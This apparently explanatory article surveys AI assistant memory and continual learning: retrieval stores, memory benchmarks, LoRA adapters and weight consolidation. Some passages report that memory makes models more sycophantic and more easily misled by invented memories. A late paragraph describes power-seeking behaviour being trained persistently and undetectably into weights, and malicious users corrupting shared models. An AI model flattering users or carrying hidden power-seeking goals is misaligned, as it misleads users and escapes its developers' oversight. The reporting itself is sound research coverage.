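A very long window is best at keeping useful information without instructions, since it keeps everything that enters it. The owner's corrections to Nadia's emails would be there in both versions, whether or not anyone had recognized them as a lesson. A remark the owner made in the warehouse would be missing unless somebody recorded it. Epoch AI accepts that firms would have to digitize much more of their work and share it with the model.

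Context windows are nearly long enough to pass the durability test for text. Four weeks of full-time work come to about 2 million tokens at Epoch AI's rate, twice the current window. A window of a few million tokens would be enough, as long as the software stored the text and supplied it again each time. Screenshots of the same four weeks would take 288 million tokens.

When a warehouse moves from Leeds to Hull, adding the new address to the context window doesn't damage other facts, whereas training the weights made a model worse on Wikipedia facts that had not changed. But the Leeds address also stays in the context, along with every delivery time calculated from it. Each time the model answers a question, it has to work out which statements still hold, and the number of outdated statements grows every month.

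Selective recall depends more on the model than on the size of its context window. GPT-6 Astra can find a requested item among nearly a million tokens, but a model has to bring up the rust without being asked, and a larger window gives it more irrelevant material to leave out.

A context window alone fails the test for consolidation, because the test removes the original records. With the records present, a capable model could well notice that the supplier's delays follow public holidays, but it would have to notice this again in the next session unless it had written the conclusion down. Epoch AI proposes that models use idle time to look for such connections and store the results, either as text or as a learned set of keys and values. Training adjusts the learned keys and values directly, so they could capture know-how that is hard to put into words. This method would leave the model's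 weights unchanged but would still involve training on experience. Some critics regard a long context without any such training as a mere workaround.

It is harder to judge whether a long context window lets a model integrate what it reads into skill. In-context learning improves later work, as Patel saw with his essays, and in some experiments it outperforms systems designed for memory. A model that has read a hundred of Nadia's orders will probably handle the next one better. But retrieval scores don't show whether another thousand orders would improve it further, which matters because Patel's complaint was about improvement that continues for months.

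Even a model that kept improving this way would have trouble sharing what it had learned. Patel wanted AI workers to pool their experience across jobs. A thousand copies, each with a working year of text, would together produce 25 billion tokens, more than twice the largest window Epoch AI considers. Developers could instead train one set of weights on all of that text, and every copy could then use those weights without needing the text in its context window.

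## Selective recall: finding the right memory and ignoring the rest

A longer context window lets an assistant read more of its past, but the model still has to work out which parts matter. When the beach bar placed its order, Nadia remembered the seaside hotel's complaint about rusting chairs. If her firm had only kept the complaint on file, that would have been storage. A colleague could have found it by searching for "rust", but would have had to think of rust first. Selective recall means the beach bar's order brings the complaint to mind without a search, but an order from an inland restaurant doesn't.

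### How a retrieval store chooses memories

Memory systems for AI agents usually start from a retrieval store. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a plain version, which they built to compare with their own system:

1. Software splits the past conversation into chunks of a fixed length, such as 256 tokens.
2. An embedding model, a neural network separate from the assistant, converts each chunk into a vector, the list of numbers that represents its meaning.
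3. When the user asks a question, the embedding model converts that into a vector too, and the software scores every chunk by its similarity to the question.
4. The software selects the k chunks with the highest scores.
5. It copies them into the context window along with the question, and the language model answers.

The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a memory's vector m:

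cos(q, m) = (q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + …) / (|q| × |m|)

Here |q| is the length of the vector, √(q₁² + q₂² + …). The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show how this can go wrong. Let them stand for food, health and home life. A user asks, "What should I make for dinner?", which becomes (4, 0, 3). The store holds three notes:

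- "Made mushroom risotto for dinner on Friday": (4, 1, 3)
- "Bought new dinner plates": (3, 0, 4)
- "Takes phenelzine": (0, 4, 3)

The memory about the plates scores (4×3 + 0×0 + 3×4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The risotto memory scores 0.98 and the medicine memory only 0.36. With k = 2, the model is given only the risotto and plates memories. The medicine is phenelzine, an antidepressant that makes aged cheese dangerous to eat. Without that memory, the assistant might suggest a blue cheese pasta to someone who must not eat it.

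Setting k to 3 would solve the problem here, but in a store with thousands of notes, hundreds of remarks about meals could rank above the note about the medicine. Chunk size also matters. When Chhikara and colleagues retrieved two chunks of 256 tokens, GPT-4o mini answered 61% of questions about long conversations correctly. With two chunks of 2,048 tokens, it answered only 49% correctly, although it had eight times as much text.

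### Adding importance and age

Similarity takes no account of how much a memory matters. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model, in which the software scored memories on three things:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scores each memory by adding up its relevance, importance and recency, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the query. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when it records the memory, so cleaning a room gets a 2 and asking someone on a date gets an 8. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves about every six game days.

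Applied to the dinner question, with invented ratings and dates, the formula gives these scores:

| Note | Importance | Last retrieved | Score | Score if the medicine note was last retrieved three months ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risotto | 2 | 2 days ago | 1.90 | 2.13 |
| Plates | 1 | 1 week ago | 0.97 | 1.51 |
| Medicine | 9 | Yesterday | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The medicine note now comes first, as it should, but only if the software retrieved it recently. If the software hasn't retrieved it for three months, it comes last, even though the user still takes the medicine. Importance ratings have the same weakness as the summaries used in context compaction, because the model produces both before it knows what will matter later.

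The characters also drew conclusions from their memories. Two or three times a day, the software gave the model a character's 100 latest records and had it list questions those records could answer. The software then retrieved memories for each question and stored the model's conclusions as new memories. With this step, a character named Klaus chose to spend an hour with Maria, who shared his interest in research, rather than Wolfgang, a neighbor he often passed but hardly knew, whom he chose without it. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use the three-part score.

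### Paging, extracted facts and running notes

A language model can also decide when to search. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows from paging, in which a computer moves data between its fast memory and its disk. When the context window is about 70% full, the software warns the model, which can then save important facts. When the window is full, the software replaces enough old messages with a summary to free perhaps half of it, and keeps the full messages in a database that the model can search at any time. A model that writes its own searches could check for medicines before it suggests dinner, which the plain retrieval store cannot do.

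MemGPT raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on questions about earlier chats from 35.3% to 93.4%, but without MemGPT the model had only a summary of those chats. The questions also referred explicitly to an earlier conversation, which cued the model to search. In ordinary use, a request may give no such cue, and the model may not search for a memory it needs. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls this "memory blindness" and notes that it is hard to detect because the only symptom is a slightly worse answer.

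Mem0 stores facts rather than chunks of conversation. After each exchange, a language model reads it together with the ten previous messages and a summary of the whole conversation, and extracts the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar stored memories. The model then adds the fact, uses it to extend an existing memory, deletes a memory that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. If the furniture firm's warehouse moves from Leeds to Hull, the model can delete the note about Leeds.

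The company behind Mem0 stopped using this method in April 2026. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), updates sometimes erased important parts of the original fact, and deletions removed information that would have been useful later. The new version only adds facts, so Leeds and Hull both stay in the store. Its search combines scores for similar meaning, shared keywords, and shared names of people, places or things. It also records what the assistant has said, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3", which the old version often ignored.

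Another design from 2026 doesn't use search. *Observational Memory* (Barnes, 2026) describes a system from the software company Mastra in which one background model turns old messages into short dated notes. A second model occasionally condenses the notes by combining related ones and removing outdated ones. The assistant has all the notes in its context window, about 30,000 tokens on average in Mastra's tests. This means a search can't miss the medicine note, but the model still has to connect it with dinner.

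### Tests of recall over long histories

Developers compare these systems mainly on two tests from 2024. One is LoCoMo, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Language models played pairs of people who chat over many sessions, and human annotators corrected the conversations. Each person has a personality and a timeline of life events. The version in common use has ten conversations and 1,540 questions. *AMA* (2026) counts 841 questions that need a single fact, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 that draw on wider knowledge.

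In 2025, Mem0 scored 66.9% on LoCoMo, while the same language model without Mem0 scored 72.9% by reading each conversation in full. Mem0 was faster, with 95% of its answers arriving within 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the full text. The 2026 version of Mem0 scores 92.5%.

That is close to what a perfect system would score. *We audited LoCoMo* (Penfield Labs, 2026) found errors in 99 of the official answers, so a system that got everything right would score about 93.6%. Penfield Labs, which has its own memory product, also wrote vague, incorrect answers on the right topic, and the language model that grades the test accepted 63% of them.

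LoCoMo originally included questions about things nobody had said, to test whether a system would say that it didn't know. Chhikara and colleagues left these questions out because they had no reference answers, and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) left them out because most of the systems it compared did not support them. A high score on the remaining questions doesn't show whether a system invents memories.

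LongMemEval, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), uses conversations between a user and an assistant. Its 500 questions separate five abilities:

- Information extraction is recalling a detail that the user or the assistant mentioned.
- Multi-session reasoning is combining details from several conversations.
- Knowledge updating is giving the latest version of a fact that has changed.
- Temporal reasoning is working out when things happened and in what order.
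- Abstention is saying "I don't know" when the history doesn't contain the answer.

The user often reveals a fact in passing, for example by asking about car insurance without saying they bought a car. Wu and colleagues hide these conversations among unrelated ones. The standard version of the test has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and a longer one has 1.5 million.

In August 2024, LongMemEval tested ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, on 97 of its questions, with only three to six conversations for each. ChatGPT answered 58% correctly from memory, while GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the conversations. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts in its memory as the chats went on.

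Scores on the standard version have since risen steeply:

| Type of question | Mem0, older version | Mem0, April 2026 | Observational Memory, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail from the user | 94.3% | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| Detail from the assistant | 46.4% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| User's preference | 76.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Changed fact | 79.5% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| Time and order | 51.1% | 97.0% | 95.5% |
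| Several conversations | 70.7% | 88.0% | 87.2% |

Barnes reports an overall score of 94.87% for Observational Memory, and Mem0 reports 94.4%, but they calculate the total differently. Barnes gives each type of question equal weight, so the 30 questions about preferences count as much in total as the 133 that span several conversations. If every question counts equally, Observational Memory scores 93.6% (468 out of 500), slightly below Mem0.

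Another team's paper, *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), reports much lower scores for Mem0, 57% and 59%, using two lighter language models. It cites the 2025 paper for Mem0, so the scores are probably for the older version, for which the company reports 67.8%. The difference in models could explain much of the remaining gap.

Mastra's results also depend heavily on the choice of model. Observational Memory scored 84.2% when GPT-4o wrote the answers and 94.9% when GPT-5 mini did, with the same model taking the notes in both cases. GPT-4o scored only 82.4% when it received just the conversations that contained the answer, so many of its mistakes were not failures to find the right memory.

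A near-perfect score on LongMemEval would show that an assistant can answer questions about some 50 past conversations, including questions about facts that changed. That is useful, and assistants could not do it in 2024. But Penfield Labs points out that the benchmark's 115,000 tokens of conversation fit easily into a current context window, so a system can pass without selecting anything. A system can also tell from most of the questions what to look for. The 30 preference questions are an exception, because they test whether the assistant uses what it knows about the user in a new answer. The latest systems do very well on them.

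BEAM, a newer test, uses histories too long for most context windows. Mem0 scores 64.1% with a million tokens of history and 48.6% with ten million (about 100 working days of text at Epoch AI's rate). The score stays high on questions about preferences, at 90.4%, but falls from 65.2% to 26.1% on questions that combine several conversations and from 61.8% to 16.3% on questions about time. Mem0's explanation is that similar remarks recur throughout a long history, which makes the right one harder to find.

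*Locomo-Plus* (2026) comes closer to the case of Nadia's rusting chairs, because its new questions depend on a connection that nobody states. In an example from Penfield Labs, a user says, "I just adopted a rescue dog", and much later asks what pet food to buy. As the conversations grew longer, recall of simple facts stayed steady, while performance on the unstated connections collapsed. The comparison used 100 cases of each kind. Stronger models may do better, but high scores on the older tests don't show that they will.

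### Outdated and contradictory memories

A system that overwrites old facts can lose a correct memory to one mistaken update, while a system that keeps everything has to decide which version is true each time it answers. Mem0's score on changed facts in LongMemEval rose from 79.5% to 93.6% after it stopped overwriting old facts and started keeping them, although the company improved its search at the same time. On BEAM, however, contradiction resolution is Mem0's worst category at a million tokens, with a score of 35.7%, which drops to 32.5% at ten million.

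Dates help in simple cases. A question about the warehouse should retrieve both the Leeds and the Hull notes, and the model can go by the newer one. But a note that reads "Delivery to Bristol takes two days" may give a time calculated from Leeds without saying so. If the search returns only that note, the model can't tell from it that the time is out of date. Storing the reason with each fact would help, but only if the model included it when writing the note. Consumer products have similar trouble, and ChatGPT still failed a quarter of OpenAI's own time-sensitive test in 2026.

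*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* introduces a test of memory for facts that keep changing, with 322 questions about conversations of roughly 165 or 600 turns. The paper's own memory system, StateMem, beat every other memory system tested. On LongMemEval, however, StateMem scored 65.6% with the stronger of its two models, slightly less than the 66.6% the same model scored by reading the whole history.

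### Memories that intrude

An assistant can recall a true and current fact and still be wrong to mention it. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions based on the people in LoCoMo. In some, the user asks about something unrelated, or only superficially related, to the stored memories. In others, the user states a falsehood, takes one side of a moral dilemma or refers to an event that never happened, and the assistant should not simply agree. The rest test whether the assistant keeps bringing up the same memories.

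Hu and colleagues tested six language models, and adding memory lowered the scores of all of them, by between 26% and 61% relative to the same model without it. For GPT-4o mini, the systems that recalled more were also worse at holding back:

| Memory system | Recall (LoCoMo) | Restraint (OP-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 83.1 |
| Plain retrieval store | 48.7 | 56.0 |
| MemU | 56.8 | 40.5 |
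| MEMOS | 77.9 | 41.9 |

In one reproduction, Mem0 scored only 6.1 on LoCoMo, compared with 66.9 in the 2025 paper, so something probably went wrong with the reproduction's setup.

Part of the drop is unavoidable, since a model without information about the user can't bring up the user's hobbies. But memory also made GPT-4o mini easier to mislead. Its score for resisting false statements fell from 81 to between 38 and 44, and its score for rejecting invented memories fell from 68 to between 22 and 27. Many LoCoMo results leave out questions about invented memories.

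One cause is that the plain search algorithm always returns a fixed number of chunks, however poor the best match is. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems returned many entries even for unrelated questions, and that the models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention per token as the question.

Discarding memories below some similarity score would remove the unrelated ones, but not those that only look relevant. When a question was superficially related to the user, the memories that MemU retrieved had a similarity of around 80%. In the dinner example, a cutoff of 0.5 would keep the memory about the plates and drop the one about the medicine. Similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, and a memory can share a topic with a question without affecting the answer.

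*PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models and found a median failure rate of 53% for leakage, in which a memory from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another. For flattery caused by stored beliefs, the median was above 90%. Models that made good use of helpful memories were not reliably better at resisting harmful ones. The test was built to provoke these failures, so its results don't show how often they happen in ordinary conversation.

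Evidence from real users also suggests that memory can increase flattery. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people. Giving a model a memory profile of the user tended to increase excessive agreement, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after reading artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from extra context regardless of its content. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and also concluded that they may increase flattery.

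Presenting memories differently helps a little. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted the same memories by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Across seven models, their best format reduced leakage by 8.8% on average without making the memories less useful. Developers can also instruct the model to use a memory only if it would improve the answer to the present question. A prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does this and includes the warning that "Most retrieved episodes will be off-topic." But the model can judge only the memories it receives, so it can't mention the medicine if the search has already dropped it.

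### Why forgetting is part of recall

Storing every memory is cheap, but it makes the right one harder to find, because a search returns only a few results. As an invented example, suppose that each irrelevant memory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher than the right one, and that the software retrieves ten memories. With 10,000 irrelevant memories, about one scores higher, so the software almost always retrieves the right one. With 100,000, about ten score higher, and the right one makes the top ten less than half the time. A search that works well in its first year can therefore fail later without any change to the software. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* argues that compressing memories often matters more than accumulating them.

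An assistant can stop using an old memory without deleting it. Mem0 lowers the rank of old memories but keeps them all, so a user can still ask where the warehouse used to be. Observational Memory removes notes that later ones have replaced, which saves space but may leave the assistant unable to answer that question. When a user wants something private forgotten, however, the assistant has to delete it, not just lower its rank.

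A memory's age alone is a poor guide to whether the assistant should stop using it. Plans for a trip to Singapore are of little use once the trip is over, while a peanut allergy usually lasts for life. The dietary restrictions for the antidepressant phenelzine continue for about two weeks after the last dose, so if a user says she has stopped taking it, the assistant should keep ruling out aged cheese for those two weeks and then allow it again.

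## Consolidation: moving experience into the weights

A store of notes gets harder to search as it grows, so developers condense it. They call this consolidation, and also use the word for training a model on its experience until it no longer needs the notes. OpenAI's "dreaming" only rewrites text, while the overnight training by Dennis and colleagues changes the model's weights.

### Deleting the notes and asking again

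Suppose software reads three months of Nadia's orders and writes the note "This supplier delivers late after public holidays." Someone then deletes the orders. An assistant with the note in its context window can still warn a client before the next holiday, so it passes the earlier test for consolidation, which removes only the original records. To find out whether the weights have changed, a tester would also delete the note and ask about the next delivery in a new conversation. If the assistant still gives the warning, and the same model gave no warning before training, the knowledge is in the weights.

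Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, turn this test into two numbers. The consolidation rate is the share of the notes' benefit that survives without them:

consolidation rate = (trained model without notes − original model without notes) / (original model with notes − original model without notes)

The retention rate is the trained model's score on unrelated tasks divided by the original model's score on them.

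In one experiment, an open model with 20 billion weights completed 60.3% of simulated customer-service tasks on its own and 64.7% with a summary of earlier experience in its context window. After training, it completed 62.0% without the summary, so the consolidation rate was (62.0 − 60.3) / (64.7 − 60.3), or about 39%. Another version of the training lowered the model's success rate to 56.3%, even though it kept 98.5% of its score on unrelated tasks, so a model can fail to learn from experience even when it retains nearly all of its other abilities.

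Condensing text also has problems. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents that kept rewriting their experience into general lessons. In several simulated environments, the agents improved briefly and then got worse, sometimes performing below agents with no memory. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without notes, but its accuracy fell sharply as it kept revising its notes about them. One cause was that the agents drew shared lessons from experiences that had little in common. Developers who condense notes therefore have good reason to keep the original records.

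### Small added matrices

Most experiments on consolidation into weights use LoRA, the technique behind the overnight training. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W, and training changes only these. Researchers call B and A an adapter. Software can store an adapter as a separate file for each user or add BA to W permanently.

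O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts in sequence, merging each adapter into the model before training the next. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. When trained on little more than a bare statement of a fact, the model could often repeat it but not use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. Training on 24 varied examples of each fact largely fixed this.

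After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 46% of questions about the first nineteen if it had been trained on varied examples of every fact, and 1% if it had been trained on a repeated statement of each. In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues varied the training for one original fact separately from the training for ten later facts. The table shows how often the model could still use the original fact at the end.

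| Training for the original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model kept a fact depended almost entirely on how it learned later facts, so a developer can't protect an old memory just by teaching it more carefully. Even with the better method, the model answered fewer than half of the questions about earlier facts correctly.

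An adapter for each user can beat notes on recent events. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight simulated users with more than a hundred sessions each. After every session, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher has the user's recent memories in its window, while the student has only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's.

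A 9-billion-parameter student model answered 59.9% of questions correctly with no memories in its context window, compared with 47.8% using a retrieval store and 51.9% with the window full of extracted memories. The training method mattered a great deal, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached only 36.9%.

When Fang and colleagues asked the same questions 80 sessions later, the student had lost its advantage. Its accuracy had fallen to 32.4%, compared with 40.1% for the retrieval store. The student also invented salaries and body weights that users had never mentioned. A search of stored text can return nothing, but a model gets no comparable sign that a fact is missing from its weights. The students declined questions with no recorded answer only because their training included examples of declining. Without those examples, their accuracy on such questions fell from 88% to 1%.

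Replaying old answers during training reduced the forgetting, but it also retaught the model outdated facts. For Nadia's firm, replaying answers about the Leeds warehouse would undo what the model learned about Hull, so a developer has to correct old examples before reusing them.

Fang and colleagues got their best result, 66.1%, by checking the student's answers against a text store and having the original model answer again from the text when the check failed. But the student's lead over the best text method shrank from 9.4 percentage points with a 4-billion-weight model to 8.0 with 9 billion and 1.2 with 27 billion. The lead may well disappear in the much larger models behind the main assistants.

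### Changing only a few memory slots

LoRA adds few new weights, but they affect everything the model does. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to change only the weights that matter for the new fact. Their model had a memory layer, which is a table with a million slots. The model looks up a few dozen of them for each token. Some slots help with grammar or other general tasks, so changing them would make the model worse at many things.

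To avoid those slots, the software scores each one:

score = share of lookups × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

The share of lookups is the fraction of the new training text's lookups that go to the slot. N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison sample, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of lookups. If all 1,000 ordinary batches use one of them, its score is 0.01 × log(1) = 0. If only nine use the other, its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in this experiment.

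Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then measured its score on other general-knowledge questions. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods.

These figures come from the settings that worked best for each method. With a different optimization procedure, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less but also learned less. A larger limitation is that Lin and colleagues' method requires a model with a memory layer. They also concede that a retrieval store is the natural solution for trivia today, and are more interested in what search handles badly, such as getting better at programming through practice.

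### Models that write their own training data

O'Neill and colleagues used a separate model to write their varied examples. In SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model learns to write its own. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained it in a loop:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of statements that follow from it.
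2. For each set, software trains a copy of the model on the statements with LoRA.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software trains the original model to write more like the set whose copy scored best.

Accuracy on questions about passages no longer in the window rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own statements worked better as training data than statements from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But the loop takes a lot of compute, because every candidate set requires its own round of training. It also requires questions with known answers, and nobody has written such questions about the habits of Nadia's customers.

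Zhang and colleagues, whose two rates measure consolidation, do not use the exam in their system, Cortex. Instead, the model reads a text and writes questions that the text might later help answer. The model with the text in its context window then acts as teacher for the model without it, as in the experiment by Fang and colleagues. One version of Cortex leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds a few new ones for each update.

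They used this version to make 50 factual edits to a 14-billion-weight model. The model kept 88.9% of the benefit of having each fact in its context window and 99.8% of its score on unrelated tests. The best established fact-editing method kept 28.5% of the benefit. The 88.9% is far higher than the 46% accuracy after twenty facts in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, but the two scores measure different things. Cortex also used a larger model, fresh weights for every fact and practice on earlier questions. Together, the experiments suggest that forgetting depends heavily on the training method and isn't a fixed property of language models.

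Fifty facts are very few, and the update for each fact added 740,000 weights. At that rate, 10,000 facts would add 7.4 billion weights, more than half the size of the original model. Training on many facts at once would add fewer weights, but it preserved less of the benefit in some tests.

A model's weights can also store experience of a task. Zhang and colleagues trained models on summaries and successful attempts from 140 text-based games in which an agent does household chores. In new games, one model's improvement over its starting score was about 30% larger than its improvement from the summaries alone, but its score on unrelated tests fell by about 12%.

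An agent could do such training in the middle of a job. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that does this as an alternative to context compaction. When its context window fills up, the agent turns its session into questions and answers, trains an adapter on them, and then continues.

### Networks that change while they read

Test-time training adjusts some of a model's weights to the text it is currently processing. This may help the model with that text, but it doesn't necessarily create a memory. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a version that resets the weights before each new input, and the model did not steadily improve across the three subjects it studied. Because of the reset, the change doesn't last long enough to test whether the model still remembers something after its notes are deleted.

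Titans, an architecture that Google researchers published in December 2024, runs a small memory network alongside the main model. According to Transformer, the small network changes its weights as it reads something surprising, meaning something that produces a large prediction error, while the main model's weights stay fixed. The tenth time a hotel's request for deliveries before seven appears in the text, the error is small and the weights change little. To carry this memory into another conversation, a product would have to save the small network separately for each user.

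Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nested Learning* that the parts of today's models update at only two speeds. Attention responds to every new token, while the weights that hold general knowledge never change after training. Their model, Hope, has parts that update at a range of speeds in between. The faster parts soon lose what they learned, while the slower parts keep knowledge longer. If a fast part loses something, the model can recover some of it from a slower one.

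Hope did better than standard models on several benchmarks, but the publication Transformer reports that it had at most 1.3 billion weights and that Google did not test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. The textbook author Bing Liu told Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model forget a little less. Behrouz also doubted that it would be enough for continual learning.

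A system can also produce an adapter without training it for each user. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* uses a hypernetwork, a second network whose output is a set of weights. Developers train the hypernetwork once, and it can then read a user's sessions one by one, update a fixed-size numerical summary, and turn that summary into an adapter.

On the LoCoMo memory test, a 4-billion-weight model answered 22.0% of questions correctly with this adapter alone, 40.6% with retrieved text alone and 51.6% with both. The adapter helped most when the search had missed the relevant passage, but it still added four or five points when the researchers supplied the right passage, so it did more than make up for failed searches. On LongMemEval, however, the combined system scored 43.4%, while Mem0's text memory scored 49.7% with the same model, a difference that could be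 due to chance.

### A model that repaired itself

Fan and colleagues let a 27-billion-weight model edit itself, and it gained 6.6 percentage points without any training. After seeing its graded answers to practice problems, the model wrote code that changed its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times in a session, for instance to compare its answers with and without an edit.

When the model failed, it was usually because it didn't stop generating text. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. Its most successful edit added 0.5 to a single setting, the time-step bias, in every layer of one type. After this edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens, and accuracy on the 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

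This is self-repair. The practice problems helped the model find a fault, but the edit recorded nothing about them, so if someone deleted the problems and then asked about them, the edited model would presumably know no more than it did before the edit.

The edits also did not build on one another. Accuracy rose over eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights, and each edit the model submitted replaced the previous one. A system with long-term memory would have to start each session from what it had learned in the last.

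Before the model could adopt an edit, software tested it on problems withheld from the model, and the model withdrew its edits in five of the eight sessions. Training on a user's experience needs a similar check, since some updates do more harm than good.

### Retraining on everyone's conversations

Companies can already move experience into weights by training a new model partly on conversations with the old one, where users allow it. Like the neocortex in complementary learning systems theory, the new model learns in small steps from a mixture of old and new material. Developers can continue training an existing model and mix in a sample of older text, so Transformer overstates the work when it writes that they have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. But users still have to wait for the next release to benefit.

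This method preserves what many users have in common. If thousands of order coordinators correct an assistant's mistakes on the same customs form, the next model may fill in the form correctly for everyone, with no notes in its window. It would then pass the test of deleting the notes and asking again, but it would fail the same test on the delivery hours of Nadia's hotel. Retraining can therefore pool experience across jobs, as Patel hopes AI will do, but it is slow and loses most of what is particular to one job.

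It is also hard to tell how far a correction should apply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes learning from what users write after a model's reply. If Nadia responds to a draft with "shorter, please", she may want all her emails shorter, only emails to this client, or just this one. Some user replies give no reliable reason to change the model. A person can also misjudge how far a correction applies, but an error in a shared model affects every user.

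Fang and colleagues think workflows and preferences that thousands of people share are the most natural things to train into weights. Their token counts support this. Training an adapter breaks even with putting the whole history in the context window after about 600 questions, but breaking even with a retrieval store takes on the order of 100,000, which one person is unlikely to ask. These counts leave out the training itself.

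### Why products rarely train weights for each user

Even a training method that caused no forgetting would be expensive. Dennis and colleagues estimated a cost of $5 per user per night, which would come to $2.5 billion a night for 500 million users. A company could spend less by training only when there was something worth learning, and the price should fall, but saving a line of text costs almost nothing by comparison.

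Serving personal adapters also costs more. A company can run many people's requests through one copy of the weights at once, but the hardware also has to load a different set of matrices for each person's adapter. Storage is a smaller problem, because an adapter takes up about as much space as a short iPhone video, according to Transformer. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. With each new model, the company would have to retrain every user's adapter, whereas the new model can read the old notes immediately.

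Privacy is simpler to protect when each user has a separate adapter. If a user wants the assistant to forget everything, the company can delete that user's adapter. The safest way to remove a single fact is to train a new adapter on everything else, which requires the company to keep the original conversations.

Training the model to stop mentioning a fact is less reliable. O'Neill and colleagues examined facts that a model could no longer answer any questions about. Training had made the original statement of each fact more likely, and typically 69% of that increase remained. Zhang and colleagues trained models not to answer questions about ten selected subjects. This worked almost completely in one model. Across three models, general reasoning hardly suffered, but scores on neighboring subjects fell by roughly 9 to 20 points out of 100. Zhang and colleagues warn that refusing to answer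 doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If the company had trained the fact into weights that all users share, it would find it even harder to promise a user that nothing remained.

Each change to the weights also calls earlier safety tests into question, a point the computer scientist Yejin Choi made at Davos in early 2026, as Transformer reports. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) regards the loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of continual learning in deployed models. The benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals that follow a model's release all refer to one exact set of weights.

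The worry is reasonable, because a short text can have a lasting effect on a model's behavior. Zhang and colleagues took instructions of fewer than 400 tokens that made a model act as if it wanted power, and trained the effect into the weights. Two models kept about 95% to 100% of the effect without the instructions and wrote as fluently as before, so a user might not notice a problem. Giving each user a separate adapter would limit such damage to one person, but the company would have millions of slightly different models to test. If all users shared the same weights, the company would have only one model to test, but malicious users could try to corrupt it for everyone.

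### Assistants in late 2026 and two companies that want to change them

As of December 2026, no widely used assistant is known to update its weights from one person's use. Fang and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, wrote in November that the memory of agents in commercial use is almost entirely text. The companies' descriptions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit this, since users can turn off training and keep memory on. None of the three companies has described a feature that updates weights from one person's use, though a company could be running an experiment without announcing it.

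The startup Engram is trying to sell one to businesses. Its founders include Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory fine-tuning, and Dan Biderman, who led a 2024 study showing that LoRA both forgets and learns less than full fine-tuning. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, they say they train a separate model for each team and are working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. Engram usually starts from open models because it needs access to the weights.

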